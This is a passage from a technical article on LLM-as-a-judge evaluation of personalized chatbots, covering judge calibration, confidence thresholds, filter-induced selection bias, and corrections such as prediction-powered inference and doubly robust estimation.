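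When judges state a probability directly, they usually err the other way, toward overconfidence. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that their confidence significantly overstates their correctness. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested this on 490 pairs. Where the judge's stated probability that reply A would win averaged 88%, A won 76% of the time. Probabilities taken from the model's output tokens were less accurate, averaging 98% where the win rate was 61%. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) gets better-calibrated estimates from a judge's hidden states, but this requires access to the model's internals.

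Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful filter. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a reward model that allows for uncertainty about each user's preferences. On PRISM, its probabilities differed from the observed rates by 2.7 points on average, compared with 8.4 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, was 0.224, compared with 0.25 for a model that gives every pair a 50% chance. The 50% model would be perfectly calibrated on randomly ordered pairs, but no threshold could separate its good predictions from its bad ones.

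Testers also should not choose a judge by how confident it is. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about a user, had them write personalized text, and asked them to identify unsupported claims in their own work. Each model ranked its own claims moderately well. But the models that flagged the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most (correlation −0.60, with an interval that just includes zero). Qwen3-8B flagged 13% of its claims, while an independent judge flagged 49% of them.

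It is better to set the threshold from labeled data than to pick a round number. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The tester counts the judge's errors on human-labeled pairs above each candidate threshold, calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate, and picks a threshold whose bound is within the acceptable limit. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses such a bound for judgments of correctness, and its judge abstains when it is too uncertain.

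GPT-4 made 12 errors in 120 confident PRISM predictions, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 16% on its error rate. A tester who had fixed the confidence threshold in advance could therefore claim at least about 84% accuracy, but not 90%. The claim would apply to average accuracy over similar pairs, not to every user, and would be weaker if the pairs came from few people.

### Confident about the user or about the reply?

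The prompt defined certainty as evidence in the profile, so removing most of the profile should have removed most of the confident predictions, and on OpinionQA it did. GPT-4 made 480 confident predictions with the full profile and 239 with only location, education and ethnicity. In Dong and colleagues' preprint, it made 10 with religion alone.

On PRISM, the preprint reports a much smaller drop, from 120 confident predictions with the full profile to 92 with religion alone. GPT-4 was right on 81 of those 92 (88%). The 92 predictions cover 9% of all pairs, and someone's religion is very unlikely to be direct evidence of which reply they prefer in that many. More likely, GPT-4 was confident because one reply was plainly better.

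The published version suggests the opposite, because in it GPT-4 made no confident PRISM predictions from a single trait. But these are the runs with missing pairs and implausibly low accuracy. The chart for education also puts all of GPT-4's scores in a single bin, and it seems unlikely that a judge would be equally certain about hundreds of different pairs. The religion result is more plausible, but nobody appears to have confirmed it.

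Running the judge without a profile on the same 120 confident pairs would help show whether the filter selects pairs on which the profile improves accuracy. If that judge also got about 106 right, the profile would be adding almost nothing there. If it got about 82 right, close to its overall rate of 68.5%, the filter would have selected pairs on which the profile helps. The published totals are compatible with either result. Assuming that the scores without a profile are GPT-4's, the profile added about 41 correct predictions overall, and these could be mostly inside or mostly outside the confident group.

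A conclusive test needs more data. If exactly one of the two judges is right on 20% of pairs, a test on 120 pairs can reliably detect only accuracy gains of about 11 points or more. At 12% coverage, the 52,580 PRISM pairs left after the first filter of Ryan's benchmark would include over 6,000 on which the judge is confident. The tester should also let the unconditioned judge select its own most confident 12% and compare accuracy at equal coverage.

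Dong and colleagues recommend prioritizing confident predictions when comparing personalization methods. If those predictions are mostly about pairs with an obviously better reply, the comparison will favor the method that produces better replies for everyone and may miss differences in how well each method adapts to the user.

### Who drops out

A filter can bias a comparison even if every label it keeps is correct. Suppose users compare chatbots X and Y on 1,000 pairs. They choose X in 55% of the 800 everyday pairs and 20% of the 200 pairs about topics where tastes are unusual, so Y wins 52% of all pairs.

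Now suppose the judge is confident on 20% of the everyday pairs and 5% of the unusual ones, which leaves 160 everyday pairs and 10 unusual ones. If users' choices in the remaining pairs are typical of each group, X wins 90 of the 170, or 53%. The filter reverses the ranking and cuts the share of unusual pairs from 20% to 6%.

The numbers are invented, but some evidence supports the mechanism. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) tested four models on four datasets of abusive language and found that the models became less certain as annotators disagreed more. The models also diverged from particular demographic groups, whatever their size. In He and colleagues' study, people who often disagreed with other annotators were harder to predict. A filter that keeps only confident predictions is therefore likely to remove many choices by people with unusual tastes.

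A reward model trained on the remaining labels would also see few examples of minority preferences. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses the opposite filter, keeping a minority group's pairs only if a general reward model disagrees with the group's label, because those pairs show how the group's taste differs. This requires real labels, and some of the disagreements will be mistakes.

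Anyone who filters by confidence should compare the kept and dropped pairs by country, topic and score gap. Reweighting the kept pairs can restore the original mix of countries or topics, but not unusual choices that the filter removed within each country or topic.

### Correcting an average

Prediction-powered inference uses all the judge's predictions and a random sample of human labels. In its simplest form,

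corrected average = judge's average on all items + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample

Suppose a judge compares two chatbots on 10,000 prompts and picks the personalized one 62% of the time. Users label a random 400 of these comparisons and pick the personalized chatbot 55% of the time, while the judge picks it in 63% of the same 400. The judge's figure is 8 points too high on the sample, so subtracting 8 points from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 54%.

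The correction removes the bias but may not reduce the number of human labels needed. If the judge and the users disagree on 36% of the sample, the 95% interval for the corrected figure is about 48% to 60%, slightly wider than the 50% to 60% from the 400 users' labels alone. An improved version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its predictions are poor. If r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the users', PPI++ makes an estimate from n human labels as precise as one from up to n / (1 − r²) human labels alone.

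When both chatbots win about equally often and the judge's errors favor neither, r is roughly twice the accuracy minus 1:

| Judge's accuracy | Correlation | What 400 user labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 417 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 476 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 625 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1,111 |

At the accuracy that persona-conditioned judges reach on PRISM, correction only slightly reduces the number of human labels needed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) studied the same problem for judges of correctness in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. They proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correction can at best match the precision of twice as many human labels. In their experiments, the reduction was smaller than this limit allows.

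Correction helps much more when the alternative is trusting the judge's average. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) had GPT-5.2 rate the offensiveness of comments as people of different ages would. Confidence intervals based on its ratings alone contained the real group average only 13% of the time, and never for ages 35 to 49. Correcting the ratings with a small human sample raised that 13% to 95%.

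Mehrotra's team also tried allocating more of the human labels to groups where the model made larger errors. For people aged 50 and over, this reduced the error in the offensiveness estimate from 5.6 to 5.2 points. But the average error across age groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0, so estimates for the other groups became less accurate on the whole.

### When the labeled users are not a random sample

Simple correction fails if the people who supply labels differ from the people the estimate is meant to describe. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem when the available raters or conversations differ from the target ones and when some raters drop out.

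| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of target users | 50% | 50% |
| Share of users who gave ratings | 80% | 20% |
| Users' average rating | 70 | 50 |
| Judge's average rating | 75 | 65 |

The true target average is 60. The judge alone gives 70, and the users' unadjusted ratings give 66. The judge rates group A 5 points too high and group B 15 points too high. These errors average 7 points in the lopsided sample, so simple correction gives 70 − 7 = 63. Weighting each group's ratings by its share of the target gives an average error of 10 points and a corrected figure of 60.

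Guerdan and colleagues' doubly robust estimator generalizes this calculation:

θ̂ = average of μ̂ over target items + average of α̂ × (Y − μ̂) over source items

Here Y is a human rating, and μ̂ is a model that predicts it from the persona rating, the rater's traits and the text. The weight α̂ makes the rated items resemble the target and is zero where a rating is missing. In the example, μ̂ is the judge's rating, and the weights are 0.5/0.8 for group A and 0.5/0.2 for group B.

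The estimate is valid if either μ̂ or α̂ is good enough. If the weights are right, the second term measures μ̂'s average error on the target and removes it. If μ̂ is right, its errors average zero and poor weights do no harm. In the example, a model that predicted 70 and 50 would give 60 with any weights. (Formally, the product of the two models' errors must shrink faster than 1/√N as the number of target items N grows, so both can be somewhat wrong.)

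The researchers tested the estimator under different amounts of sampling bias and with persona ratings of varying quality. These are averages over the conditions:

| Share of 95% intervals that contained the true average | PRISM conversations | DICES conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 0% | 1% |
| Recalibrated PPI | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 93% | 86% |

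The PRISM result is weak evidence about real PRISM users because GPT-5 generated the "human" ratings, and the researchers made the persona ratings by adding controlled errors to them. DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, supplied real human ratings, and the coverage of the doubly robust intervals on it fell well short of 95%. When models imitated the DICES raters, GPT-5's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.43 and GPT-4o mini's at 0.23.

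The method also assumes that people with the same recorded traits would give the same text the same average rating in both populations. This is a strong assumption when profiles leave out so much of what determines taste. If people who dislike chatbots are more likely to quit, and no recorded trait reflects that dislike, the weights can't correct for their absence. When the same person gives several ratings, the analysis also needs standard errors clustered by person. *Handling Missing Responses Under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng et al.) analyzes this problem for this kind of estimator.

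None of these methods corrects individual labels. In the example with two chatbots, the correction lowered the personalized chatbot's win rate by 8 points, but the judge's labels still disagreed with users on 36% of pairs, and the correction doesn't show which ones. A model trained on those labels would still learn their errors.

### A procedure for each use

To rank systems, a tester should first decide how small a difference matters. Detecting a 53-to-47 split between two chatbots takes about 2,180 independent user choices, and a 60-to-40 split takes about 200. A judge with 70% accuracy reduces these numbers by at most 16%. Users should label a random sample of prompts, and the tester should correct the win rate separately for each pair of systems, since a judge biased toward long replies may favor one system over the other. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) describes an estimator for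 this purpose. The tester should keep the low-confidence predictions and call the result undecided if the corrected interval includes 50%. Without any user labels, a tester can use a judge to narrow down which systems to test on people, but shouldn't use its ranking to pick the winner.

To estimate group averages, the tester needs labels from every group and should correct each group separately. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that as few as 100 human responses can bring the bias of simulated survey results below 5%. Random error still remains. For a yes-or-no question, the margin of error is about 10 points with 100 answers and about 19 points with one answer from each of 27 people. If the labeled people are not a random sample of the group, the tester should use the doubly robust estimator and report which traits the weights include.

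Correction doesn't help with labels for one user, so the tester has to find out whether confident predictions can be trusted:

1. Collect choices from users like the target user and set the threshold on some of them.
2. On the other users' confident pairs, compare the judge with the unconditioned judge and, if possible, a pooled reward model.
3. If the profile adds nothing there, use the better of the two alternatives. Its labels will reflect what most people prefer.
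4. If the profile does help, accept the confident predictions and ask the user about the rest.

*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested a similar division of labor in surveys. A model imitating a crowd worker answered only when its confidence was above 75%; otherwise, the worker answered. The model's 1,933 confident answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. A system could also ask the person for a missing fact about them instead of asking for their choice. *Is He Extroverted?* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, built from television dialogue, that tests whether models can identify which missing facts about a person leave a choice ambiguous.

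The user should also check a random sample of the accepted labels, because a threshold that works on average may fail for someone with unusual tastes. Even if the user agrees with 18 of 20 sampled labels, the judge's true accuracy for that person could be from about 70% to 97%.
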